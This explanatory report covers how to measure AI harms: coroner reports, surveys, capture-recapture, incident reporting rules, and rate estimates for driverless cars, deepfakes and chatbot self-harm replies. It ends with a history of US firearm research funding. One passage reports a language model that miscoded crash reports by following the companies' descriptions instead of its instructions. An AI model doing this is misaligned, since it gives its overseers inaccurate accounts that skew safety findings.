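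Coroners in England and Wales publish reports when they think that someone could act to prevent similar deaths. Researchers can search the full text of these reports for words such as "chatbot". This is better than relying on the official categories, because Georgia Richards found that only one in five of the suicides in her study was in the correct category (quoted in slides from Government Events, 2026). As with the NVDRS narratives, though, a search will miss any case in which nobody recorded the chatbot.

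### What surveys can add

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Daily use of AI ranged from about 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain to almost 40% in Brazil. Respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

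Hospitals and courts could not have produced these figures, because most young people who use AI companions never become patients or plaintiffs. The survey also includes people who don't use them, which analysts need for comparison. Other surveys cover both users and non-users across wider age groups. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the way children use chatbots is linked to their mental health.

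Such links don't establish what caused what. As Gallup's researchers noted, lonely people may turn to AI, AI companions may affect people's social lives, or something else may explain both. Interviewing the same people again a year later would help. If companion users had become lonelier than non-users who started out equally lonely, the case against the companions would be stronger, though still not conclusive.

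Surveys are also poor at finding rare harms. If chatbots contributed to serious self-harm in one in 10,000 young people, a survey of 16,000 would include fewer than two such cases on average, and it could not include anyone who had died.

The wording of the questions matters too. Gault describes the 33% both as people who have an AI companion and as people who have used AI as one. Someone who once chatted to a general assistant when lonely might fit the second description but not the first. To measure a trend, Gallup would have to ask the same question each time.

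### Estimating how many cases nobody recorded

Analysts can use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that news reports contain 60 cases of chatbot-related self-harm and lawsuits contain 50, with 15 cases on both lists. The news list includes 15 of the 50 lawsuit cases, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all cases, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. In general:

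estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both

The two lists contain 95 different people (60 + 50 − 15), so about 105 others would be on neither. Because the overlap is only 15 people, chance could change the estimate considerably. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 193, with a 95% confidence interval from about 128 to 259.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. That assumption is clearly false for news and lawsuits, because journalists report on lawsuits and families who read the news may contact a lawyer. For example, the AI Incident Database has an entry on Sam Nelson, a California student who died of an overdose after months of asking ChatGPT about drugs. The entry includes one article based on his mother's account and another about lawsuits against AI companies.

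Suppose that 5 of the 15 shared cases reached the news only because of a lawsuit. Without those 5, the news list would have 55 cases and the overlap would be 10, so the estimate would be 55 × 50 ÷ 10 = 275. The true total is therefore probably above 200. It would be higher still if some deaths could not appear on either list, for instance because nobody ever opened the person's account.

Errors in matching can push the estimate the other way. If analysts missed three of the 15 matches, they would count an overlap of 12 and estimate 250 cases instead of 200. The codes used to join records would reduce such errors. Hospital records and company logs would probably make a better pair than news and lawsuits, since a nurse doesn't normally learn about a patient from a chatbot company. With a third list, analysts could estimate how strongly some of the lists depend on each other.

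### Should reporting be compulsory?

CSET found that relying on voluntary reporting in healthcare led to missed incidents and data that could not be compared. It recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reports with an easy way for the public to report incidents.

Researchers disagree about how much reporting to make compulsory. Dixon and Frase want organisations to report near misses as well as harm, because a near miss can reveal a new danger and what prevented the injury. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues would at first require reports only of severe, narrowly defined events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. They warn that broad or vague duties could discourage people from taking part or produce too many poor reports for the system to handle.

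For chatbots, the narrower duty seems better. Suppose 1.2 million users a week express suicidal thoughts to a company's chatbot. If the company mishandled 1% of them and each counted as a near miss, it would have to file 12,000 reports a week. It could instead report a weekly total for each model version and let independent reviewers check a random sample. Individual reports make more sense for Dixon and Frase's example of a driverless car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other cars are there.

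A company required to report deaths and serious injuries can report only those it knows about. The company that investigates complaints least would have the least to report and might look the safest. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every large provider to run the same search on a random sample of its logs each quarter and report the number of cases found, even if it is zero.

Clinicians, relatives and employees would still need a voluntary channel, since they often notice problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to disclose. Wei and Heim list the reporter's anonymity among seven choices to make in designing a reporting system. An employee who fears dismissal may report only if nobody can identify them, but then the agency can't ask follow-up questions and may not realise that several reports describe the same event. Confidential reporting, in which the agency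 knows the employee's name but doesn't tell the company, avoids both problems if employees trust the agency to keep their names secret.

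## How can counts of harm be turned into rates and warnings?

Dividing a count of harm by exposure gives a rate, but for most AI products the exposure figure is missing or secret. In 2026 two research teams tried to work around this using public data. One studied driverless cars and deepfakes, and the other how chatbots respond to people who talk about suicide. Without an exposure figure, analysts can still search reports for unusual patterns, as drug regulators do, but these patterns provide only warnings, not rates.

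### Driverless cars in the news and in official records

California requires every company that tests driverless cars on its public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total driverless miles every year. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can therefore calculate a collision rate without relying on news coverage. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check how much an analyst could learn from the AI Incident Database (AIID) alone. AIID listed 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025.

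The team wanted to assign each month to one of six phases modelled on the stages of an epidemic. "Endemic" here means a harm keeps occurring at a fairly steady level.

| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident yet |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and very rare for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and no control works yet |
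| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents stay at a high level for the amount of use |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and less severely |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

An agency might only monitor a harm during the first two phases, and send investigators when it is expanding or has become endemic without effective controls.

The method first corrects for reporting delay. Counts for the latest months are too low because some incidents have not yet reached the database. Analysts can use past delays to estimate how many are missing. If 40% of incidents normally appear within a month, and the database has six from last month, the corrected count is 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15. The latest month matters most for a warning, but its count is also the least certain, because this correction could multiply it by up to five in the deepfake data.

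The second correction divides incidents by exposure, here the miles reported to the DMV. The third adjusts for media attention. The team used Google searches to make this adjustment in the deepfake study but did not make it for cars, because they judged that bursts of coverage after a fatal crash fade quickly.

AIID turned out to be a poor guide to the official record. From January 2019 to February 2025, the correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the news data by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. (The paper gives the length of this period as 85 months, but the dates span 74.)

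The phases did not match well either. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

(15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Some of this mismatch was unavoidable. AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, while the DMV had at least one collision in every month, so the phases could match in at most 46% of them. The sources also cover different events. AIID includes incidents from other states and incidents involving Teslas that a human was supervising. One of its 2021 entries is about allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software rather than about a crash.

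In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But in AIID, which is based on news reports, the average number of incidents was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because press coverage had surged. An official who relied on AIID would have thought the danger was growing when most of it had gone.

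### Did driverless cars become safer per mile?

From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, AIID recorded 39 incidents and companies reported 23.4 million driverless miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, while the raw count stayed almost flat.

This decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues nevertheless suggest that increased driving, rather than increased danger, explains the incident counts. They may be right, but 39 incidents are too few to show it. The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles driven in only one.

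The authors prefer panels of specialists to the statistical models, but in this study they did the expert reading themselves and do not describe an outside panel. They set aside the Tesla cases and picked out three turning points in the remaining reports: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked the company's expansion, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023.

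Their reading assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents mostly follows the number of miles driven. This seems reasonable, but it largely settles in advance whether the risk per mile has risen, which a surveillance system would need to find out. The researchers acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. They had also analysed the DMV data for the same paper, so the test was not blind. A stronger test would give only the news reports to specialists who had never seen the official figures, then compare their conclusions with those figures.

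### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

For their second case, Abraham and colleagues took 296 deepfake incidents from AIID, from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody reports how many deepfakes people make, so they measured exposure by the number of stars on eight popular deepfake projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A star is roughly a bookmark. They halved the weight of each star every two years, assuming that old tools fall out of use.

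They then used a regression to predict each month's incidents from the stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a time trend. They treated the gap between the actual and predicted numbers as excess risk. This excess jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, although the raw count did not surge until 2023. Changing how quickly old stars lost weight moved the jump by a few months but did not remove it.

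Stars are a weak measure of exposure. Many people who star a project never make a deepfake, and someone who pays for a commercial face-swapping app adds no star. From February to September 2025, AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in the period, yet the excess risk was close to its long-term average because the number of stars had grown so much. The authors say they can't tell whether the risk had returned to normal or the number of stars had just grown faster than the number of incidents.

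They also conclude that early rules set by platforms can work, because the excess risk fell sharply in the three months after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020. The data can hardly support this. AIID was recording only about 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so the comparison is between two periods with about one incident each.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues first define what they want to measure in a "monitoring question", which specifies the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For chatbots, the subject is conversations between American users and conversational AI. The opportunity for harm arises when the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the AI encourages these or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

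The form of the question determines both the numerator and the denominator of the rate. If the question were about teenagers instead of conversations, both the count and the exposure would have to cover only teenagers. The team chose conversations because they could find data on them, although they note that most of the suicides reported in the press involved teenagers.

No public source gives the numbers they needed, so they built them up from several others:

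1. They estimated how many Americans used any chatbot in a given week, from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They took 0.15% of these users, because OpenAI had reported that this share of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
3. They multiplied by a share of "undesired" replies, which they derived from OpenAI's published tests of its models. This was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

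Adding up the months gave these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67 times |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Harm per conversation fell to about 56% of its earlier level, but the number of harmful conversations still rose by 1.6 million. The team calls this trend "mitigating" because use grew while harm per use fell. If both grow, the trend is "escalating". If use shrinks, the trend is "concentrating" when harm per use rises and "receding" when it falls.

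Yearly totals can hide a change of direction within the year. Under the team's assumptions, there were about 133,000 harmful conversations in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 4.33 weeks × 60%) and about 126,000 in December 2025, although seven times as many people were using chatbots by then. If the assumptions hold, monthly harm rose until the middle of 2025 and then fell steeply, a fall that the summary "harm increased in 2025" leaves out.

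### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8% and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. To calculate these weights, they assumed each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values from these ranges.

When the calculation is repeated with the rounded totals, harm per conversation clearly falls in about 82% of the draws and clearly rises in about 14%. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82%, which leaves about 69% after rounding, and divides this between "mitigating" and "escalating" in the ratio 82 to 14. The rest goes to "unclassifiable". The 58.6% for "mitigating" is therefore a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that chatbots became safer.

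These weights also cannot be used to detect errors in the data behind them. The number of users and the 0.15% appear in both the harm and the exposure estimates, so they mostly cancel out when harm is divided by exposure. The rate of harm per conversation then depends mostly on the share of undesired replies, which for every month comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The finding that this rate fell therefore largely repeats OpenAI's claim that its newer models respond better.

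OpenAI ran those tests on conversations it had selected as challenging, and it used its own definition of "undesired", which may not match what the monitoring is meant to measure. The team then applied the results to every other company, even though OpenAI's share of users had dropped to about 60% by the end of 2025. Google, the second largest, had published no comparable figure by May 2026.

Suppose a third of the 2025 conversations were on other companies' chatbots, which had not improved since 2024. The total would then be about 5 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, but to 0.7 of its 2024 level instead of 0.56, so the improvement would be a third smaller than it appeared.

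The estimate also measures bad replies rather than injuries. Some users will have come to no harm after a bad reply, and others may have hurt themselves after a reply that OpenAI would have approved.

### Choosing a denominator

The two teams tried several exposure measures, and most of them had serious problems.

| Harm | Measure of exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car crashes | Driverless miles | Only some companies publish them |
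| Harmful chatbot replies about self-harm | Conversations seeking support | One company's rate stands in for all the others |
| Deepfake incidents | GitHub stars | Stars do not measure use |
| Wrongful arrests after face recognition | Share of American cities whose police use the software | The last survey was in 2020, and it did not count searches |
| Deepfake investment scams | American adults who use the internet | The number hardly changes, however many scams people receive |

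Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the trends for wrongful arrests, investment scams, and AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. Attackers do not report their failures, so nobody knows how many attacks were attempted. Leaving a trend unclassified is better than publishing a rate with an invented denominator, and it shows officials which data to collect.

Even with good data, the choice of denominator can change whether a harm appears to have increased. Suppose that a companion app's users fall from 2 million to 1 million, but each now spends three hours a day on it instead of one. Cases of self-harm rise from 20 to 30. The rate per user has tripled, from 10 to 30 per million, but the rate per hour of use has not changed, because total use has risen from 2 million to 3 million hours a day. A parent deciding whether to allow the app needs the rate per user, while an engineer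 looking for a fault in an update would do better with the rate per hour. Companies could supply both from their logs, though a government would probably have to compel them.

### Finding a signal without knowing exposure

An agency that collects reports from the public often has no exposure figures, but it can still look for signals. In drug safety, a signal is a pattern in reports that justifies an investigation but does not prove that the product caused the harm. Finding one requires looking across many reports, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) observes that many reporting systems are not designed for this.

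A common tool is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one product's reports that mention a particular harm with the same share for all other products. Suppose an agency has 200 reports about a companion app, 20 of which mention delusions, and 5,000 reports about other chatbots, 100 of which mention delusions. The shares are 10% and 2%, so the ratio is 5.

| | Reports mentioning delusions | All reports | Share |
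|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Other chatbots | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |

The ratio is 10% ÷ 2% = 5. A common rule in drug safety is to look more closely when there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least two, and the chi-squared statistic is at least four. Here the statistic is about 55, so the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A ratio of 5 does not mean that the app's users are five times as likely to develop delusions, because the calculation doesn't include the number of users. If the app has 2 million users and the other chatbots have 10 million, each group has produced 10 reports of delusions per million users. In that case, the ratio is high only because the app's users report fewer problems of other kinds.

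The ratio can also hide a real danger. If 400 people complained about the app's new subscription price, its delusion reports would drop from 10% to 3.3% of the total, and the ratio would fall from 5 to about 1.7, even though nobody's mental health had improved. Publicity, such as a lawsuit over delusions, could raise the ratio by prompting many similar reports about the same app. The agency should therefore treat the ratio as a reason to read the 20 reports, remove duplicates, check which version each person used, and ask the company for its logs.

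### Checking every time a report arrives

An agency that recalculates its ratios every week will eventually see an alarming cluster by chance. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that allow for this, so the agency can check after every report. The tests check whether a group, such as teenagers, appears in the reports more often than its share of the product's users would suggest. The agency must therefore know roughly who uses the product.

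One version works like a series of bets. Suppose that teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users, and the agency wants a warning if they account for more than 20% of reports, twice their share of users. The agency starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the next report will come from a teenager. At one possible stake, a report from a teenager multiplies its money by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9.

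If teenagers send 20% of the reports, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If they send half, the money typically grows by about 12% with each report and reaches $290 after about 49 reports.

The agency raises the alarm at $290. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 290 chance of turning $1 into $290, however long the betting goes on. An agency watching 29 groups would therefore have at most a 10% chance (29 ÷ 290) of ever raising a false alarm. The actual method also adjusts the stake after each report, so it detects a real excess sooner.

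Dai and colleagues tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They replayed the 2021 reports in the order they arrived. With a threshold of twice the expected share, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk.

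The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which illness to look for. They suggest that an agency could have learned this from the case studies doctors published in early 2021. For chatbots, a few psychiatrists' case reports could show an agency which harm to look for.

A flagged group is not necessarily at higher risk, because some groups report harm more readily than others. Dai and colleagues show how to allow for this. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and it reports harm at most 1.25 times as readily as average, its true risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. But if worried parents made harm to teenagers twice as likely as average to be reported, the same 1.75 ratio would mean only that teenagers' risk is at least 0.875 times the average, which is not evidence of higher risk.

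The tests also require reports from individuals about a specific system. The paper expressly excludes catalogues of major accidents such as AIID, so one could not simply run the method on today's news databases.

### What a good denominator allows

Because Waymo publishes the mileage of its driverless taxis, researchers can calculate their crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did this in July 2026. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

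The comparison group is as important as the mileage. The institute compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and years, using crashes serious enough to report to the police. National figures would have included motorways and country roads where Waymo did not operate. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. If Waymo moved more of its driving to San Francisco, its overall advantage could shrink without any city becoming more dangerous.

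Waymo's cars have fewer injury claims than human drivers, and little of the difference is explained by the cars being newer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an earlier study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general, and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety technology.

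The definition of a crash matters more. Using federal crash reports, Mengesha and colleagues calculated about 9.4 incidents per million miles for all American driverless vehicles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. The institute's figure for Waymo is much lower, at least partly because companies must file federal reports for many minor bumps that no human driver would report to the police. Comparing the federal figures with the human rate of 4.06 would therefore wrongly suggest that driverless cars crash more often than people do.

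Most operators do not publish mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses the federal reports to compare the mix of crash types. (ADS stands for automated driving systems.) The share of crashes involving a single vehicle is 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it. These results can help engineers identify particular problems, but like the proportional reporting ratio, they cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall.

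Jang also found a problem with using AI to read incident reports. A language model coded the companies' written accounts of crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model coded only seven that way. Its coding followed the companies' descriptions of events, even though it had been instructed to use only the points of contact. An AI system that reads chatbot companies' incident reports could make the same mistake.

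### Harm averted

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis should count the harm that AI prevents as well as the harm it causes. Driverless cars are the clearest case. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), Waymo said in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. Loupia (2026) notes in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the figure covers 271 million miles, and that Waymo had never before expressed its safety record as crashes avoided.

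If 841 is 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo had about 185. A list of incidents would contain only the 185. A newspaper could report all of them accurately and still leave readers thinking that the cars had made the roads more dangerous.

The figure of 841 avoided crashes is less certain than the count of 185 actual crashes, because avoided crashes can only be estimated. If Waymo's estimate for human drivers were 20% too high, the true expected number would be about 855 (1,026 ÷ 1.2), and the number avoided would drop from 841 to about 670. Waymo produced this estimate itself, but the insurance institute's independent study also found a large reduction, although it measured a different kind of crash.

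Empty cars complicate the comparison further because they have no passengers to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Fewer injuries are still a benefit, but a car driving empty to its next customer doesn't replace anyone's journey, so a comparison per passenger trip would be fairer than one per mile.

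Nobody has a baseline for chatbots equivalent to the human crash rate. Some people in distress will have called a crisis line because a chatbot urged them to. The Danish search of psychiatric records found almost as many patients whom chatbots might have helped as patients they might have harmed.

A company could get better evidence by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users before the rest. Suppose each half has 10 million users, and 3,000 people in each would normally go to hospital for self-harm during the trial. If the safeguard prevented 5% of these cases, the half with it would have 2,850 cases and the other half 3,000. A difference of 150 is just about large enough to distinguish from chance. The trial would need hospital data as well as company logs, and a smaller company would not have enough users to run it.

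Even a reliable estimate of net harm should not replace the count of cases. If chatbots contributed to 100 suicides in a year and prevented 300, banning them would probably increase deaths. But some of the 100 deaths might have been preventable, and investigators would need the individual records to find out how.

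## What happened when the United States restricted firearm research?

In 1996 the US Congress barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money to promote gun control. The law did not forbid research on guns, but the agency soon stopped funding almost all of it, and Congress did not set money aside for such research again until the 2020 budget. Researchers still argue about why the CDC stopped and how much knowledge the country lost.

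### The study that started the fight

Mark Rosenberg and five colleagues launched the CDC's injury centre in 1992, according to The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence. One of the first studies it funded appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. In it, Arthur Kellermann, an emergency physician, and his colleagues examined whether people who kept a gun at home were more likely to die by homicide there.

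The researchers used a case-control design, which starts with people who have already suffered the harm and looks back for differences between them and people who have not. Their cases were 444 homicides in homes. For comparison, they found 388 people of the same sex, race and age range who lived near the victims. They asked about guns, drugs, alcohol and other risks in both groups. After adjustment for the other risks, the odds of homicide were about 2.7 times as high in homes with a gun.

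An invented example shows what an odds ratio of 2.7 means. Suppose that 50 of 100 victims had lived with a gun, compared with 27 of 100 neighbours. The odds of having a gun at home are 50 to 50, or 1, for the victims and 27 to 73, or 0.37, for the neighbours. Dividing 1 by 0.37 gives 2.7. A ratio of 2.7 means that guns were more common in the victims' homes, but it doesn't establish whether the guns caused any of the deaths.

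Lott (2019), in *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, testified to Congress that the method was misleading. Lott, an economist who runs the Crime Prevention Research Center, gave the example of applying it to hospitals. People who died in the past year would be more likely than their neighbours to have been in hospital, but only because they were already ill. Similarly, people may buy a gun because they are already in danger. Lott added that the gun kept in the home was the murder weapon in only 8 of the 444 cases, and that a count of deaths leaves out everyone who used a gun to scare off an attacker.

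The hospital comparison is a fair criticism, because Kellermann's team could adjust only for the risks they had asked about, and people do not always tell an interviewer about a drug debt or a violent former partner. If Lott's figure of 8 is right, killings with the household's own gun can explain very little of the association, and hidden differences between the homes become a more likely explanation.

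### Had the CDC taken a side?

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's most powerful gun-rights group, considered the findings biased and campaigned to shut the injury centre. Two groups of pro-gun doctors joined the campaign, and one called the CDC's investigators "liars masquerading in lab coats". By 1995 eight senators supported the campaign.

Some CDC officials had strengthened their critics' case. In 1994 the *Washington Post* quoted Rosenberg as wanting to change how Americans saw guns, much as health campaigners had done with cigarettes. A 1989 article in a medical journal had quoted another official as planning to build a case that owning guns causes deaths, though he said the journal had misquoted him. A gun owner who read these remarks could reasonably have concluded that the agency had made up its mind.

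An official's opinions don't make a study wrong. A fairer test is whether other researchers got similar results, and they largely did. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* (Chien, Gakh and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 16 observational studies that linked access to a gun with higher risks of suicide and of being a homicide victim. This makes it unlikely that the CDC's grants simply produced the answer its officials wanted. But if people in danger tend to buy guns, all 16 studies could share that bias.

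### How a rule against advocacy stopped research

The injury centre survived, but Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, added a condition, known as a rider, to the 1997 spending bill, which became law in September 1996. Under the Dickey Amendment, "none of the funds made available for injury prevention and control" at the CDC "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". The same law set aside $2.6 million of the agency's budget for research on traumatic brain injury, the exact amount the CDC had spent on firearm research the year before.

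The wording did not explain where research ended and advocacy began. Suppose a CDC study had found that locking up guns halved the number of children who accidentally shot themselves. The agency could presumably have published that result but not called for a law on gun storage. Advising parents to lock up their guns was harder to classify, and the agency could not have known how Congress would react until it gave that advice.

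The CDC's leaders also feared that Congress would cut funding for its other work, including car safety, maternal health and infectious disease. A hypothetical director with a $2 billion budget might think that $2.6 million of gun research carries a 2% chance of provoking a 10% budget cut. The expected loss would be $4 million (2% of $200 million), more than the research costs, so the director might drop the research even if they believed it was legal and useful.

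Staff had their careers to consider. David Satcher, the CDC's director, defended the gun researchers before Congress and kept some of their studies going, but the agency had shut down almost all of this work by the time he left in 1998. In 1999 his successor, Jeffrey Koplan, fired Rosenberg. Rosenberg told The Trace that Koplan gave no reason, but that he felt sure he was fired for supporting gun research. Koplan declined to be interviewed. The agency also stopped the injury centre's researchers from speaking to the press. Kellermann later wrote that no federal employee would risk a career or the agency's funding to find out what the clause allowed.

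For years Rosenberg blamed the amendment. Then he became friends with Dickey, who pointed out that the CDC itself had stopped the research. Satcher was more forgiving of the agency's later leaders because he knew how Congress might punish them.

Both are partly right. The clause did not make research impossible, since the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, came under the same wording in 2012 and still paid for gun studies. But the CDC had been the original target and had already lost money once. It resumed large-scale gun research only when Congress gave it money specifically for that work, with the clause still in force.

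### From the Tiahrt Amendment to the 2027 budget

Congress restricted data as well as money. When police recover a gun from a crime, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can trace it from the manufacturer to the shop that sold it. Researchers could use these traces to study how guns reach criminals. In 2003 Representative Todd Tiahrt, a Kansas Republican, added a rider that stopped the ATF from releasing the traces to anyone except police and prosecutors working on a criminal investigation.

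Later versions of the Tiahrt Amendment kept trace data out of civil lawsuits and required the FBI to destroy background-check data within 24 hours. The Fraternal Order of Police supported the restriction on trace data because trace requests can expose undercover officers, while an association of big-city police chiefs opposed it. In 2008 Congress explicitly allowed the ATF to publish statistical trends, but researchers still could not get the individual records.

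In 2011 Congress extended the Dickey wording to the NIH and other health agencies. In January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, President Obama ordered the CDC and other agencies to study the causes and prevention of gun violence. Congress provided no extra money. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* (Betz, Ranney and Wintemute, 2016) counted three NIH studies explicitly about firearm injury in the three years after the order.

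In 2015, the CDC published a study of shootings in Wilmington, Delaware, at the city's request. The study did not examine whether gun ownership or availability had contributed to the violence. A general programme for helping local governments paid for the study, and the agency said that it spent nothing on firearm injury prevention research that year. When Betz and colleagues searched the CDC website's A–Z index of more than 2,300 topics, they found entries for fireworks and nail guns but none for guns or firearms.

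By then Dickey had changed his mind. In a public letter to Congress in December 2015, he pointed out that researchers had made roads safer "without eliminating the automobile" and asked Congress to fund similar work on guns.

In 2018 Congress stated that the CDC could study gun violence but again provided no money, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Gun Violence*. Congress funded the research in the 2020 budget, which gave the CDC and the NIH $12.5 million each.

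The funding remains insecure. Both the President's request and the House bill for 2026 would have eliminated the CDC's share, according to the *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social scientists. The final law, which the House passed in early February 2026, kept $12.5 million for each agency. In its report, the Senate committee told the CDC to make sure its grants supported "ideologically and politically unbiased research projects". That instruction raises the old problem again, because it does not specify who decides whether a project is biased.

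The House committee's bill for 2027 would again end the CDC's $12.5 million for firearm research, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Giffords, a group that campaigns against gun violence, says in *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2026) that the bill would cut the full $25 million. Representative Mike Quigley proposed an amendment to provide $25 million for the research, but it failed, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. The Senate committee released its own health bill in November 2026, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026).

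The CDC's $12.5 million for firearm research is about 0.14% of its $9.2 billion budget, so cutting it would save very little. Even if the funding continues, the agency needs people to spend it, and it has lost many of its injury staff since 2025.

### Did gun research collapse?

In 2013 the campaign group Mayors Against Illegal Guns said that academic publishing on gun violence had fallen by 60% between 1996 and 2010. Lott replied that it had not fallen. He counted articles about firearms in medical journals and found that the number stayed roughly flat from 1996 to 2012. Over the same period, the number of medical articles on all subjects grew by 133%.

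These two claims are compatible. If the number of gun articles stays the same while the total grows to 2.33 times its earlier size, the share of articles about guns falls by 57% (1 − 1/2.33). As Lott points out, the mayors had measured the share but described its fall as a fall in publishing. He was right to correct them, but his own figures imply that research on guns fell far behind medical research as a whole.

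Lott also counted pages, and found that the total rose from 459 in 1996 to 753 in 2002, then fell to 456 in 2012. He describes this as virtually no net decrease, which is true relative to 1996, but the total fell 39% between 2002 and 2012.

Chien and colleagues looked at a wider range of journals. They searched a large database with 770 combinations of keywords, removed duplicates, and kept only studies of gun violence in the United States. They then used joinpoint regression, a method for finding the years in which a trend changes direction. The table shows how fast gun papers grew or shrank as a share of all papers in the clinical, life and social sciences.

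| Period | Average change in share per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | +17.8% | +11.1% to +24.8% |
| 1996–2002 | +3.0% | −7.6% to +14.6% |
| 2002–2011 | −8.4% | −12.8% to −3.7% |
| 2011–2018 | +20.4% | +15.1% to +26.1% |

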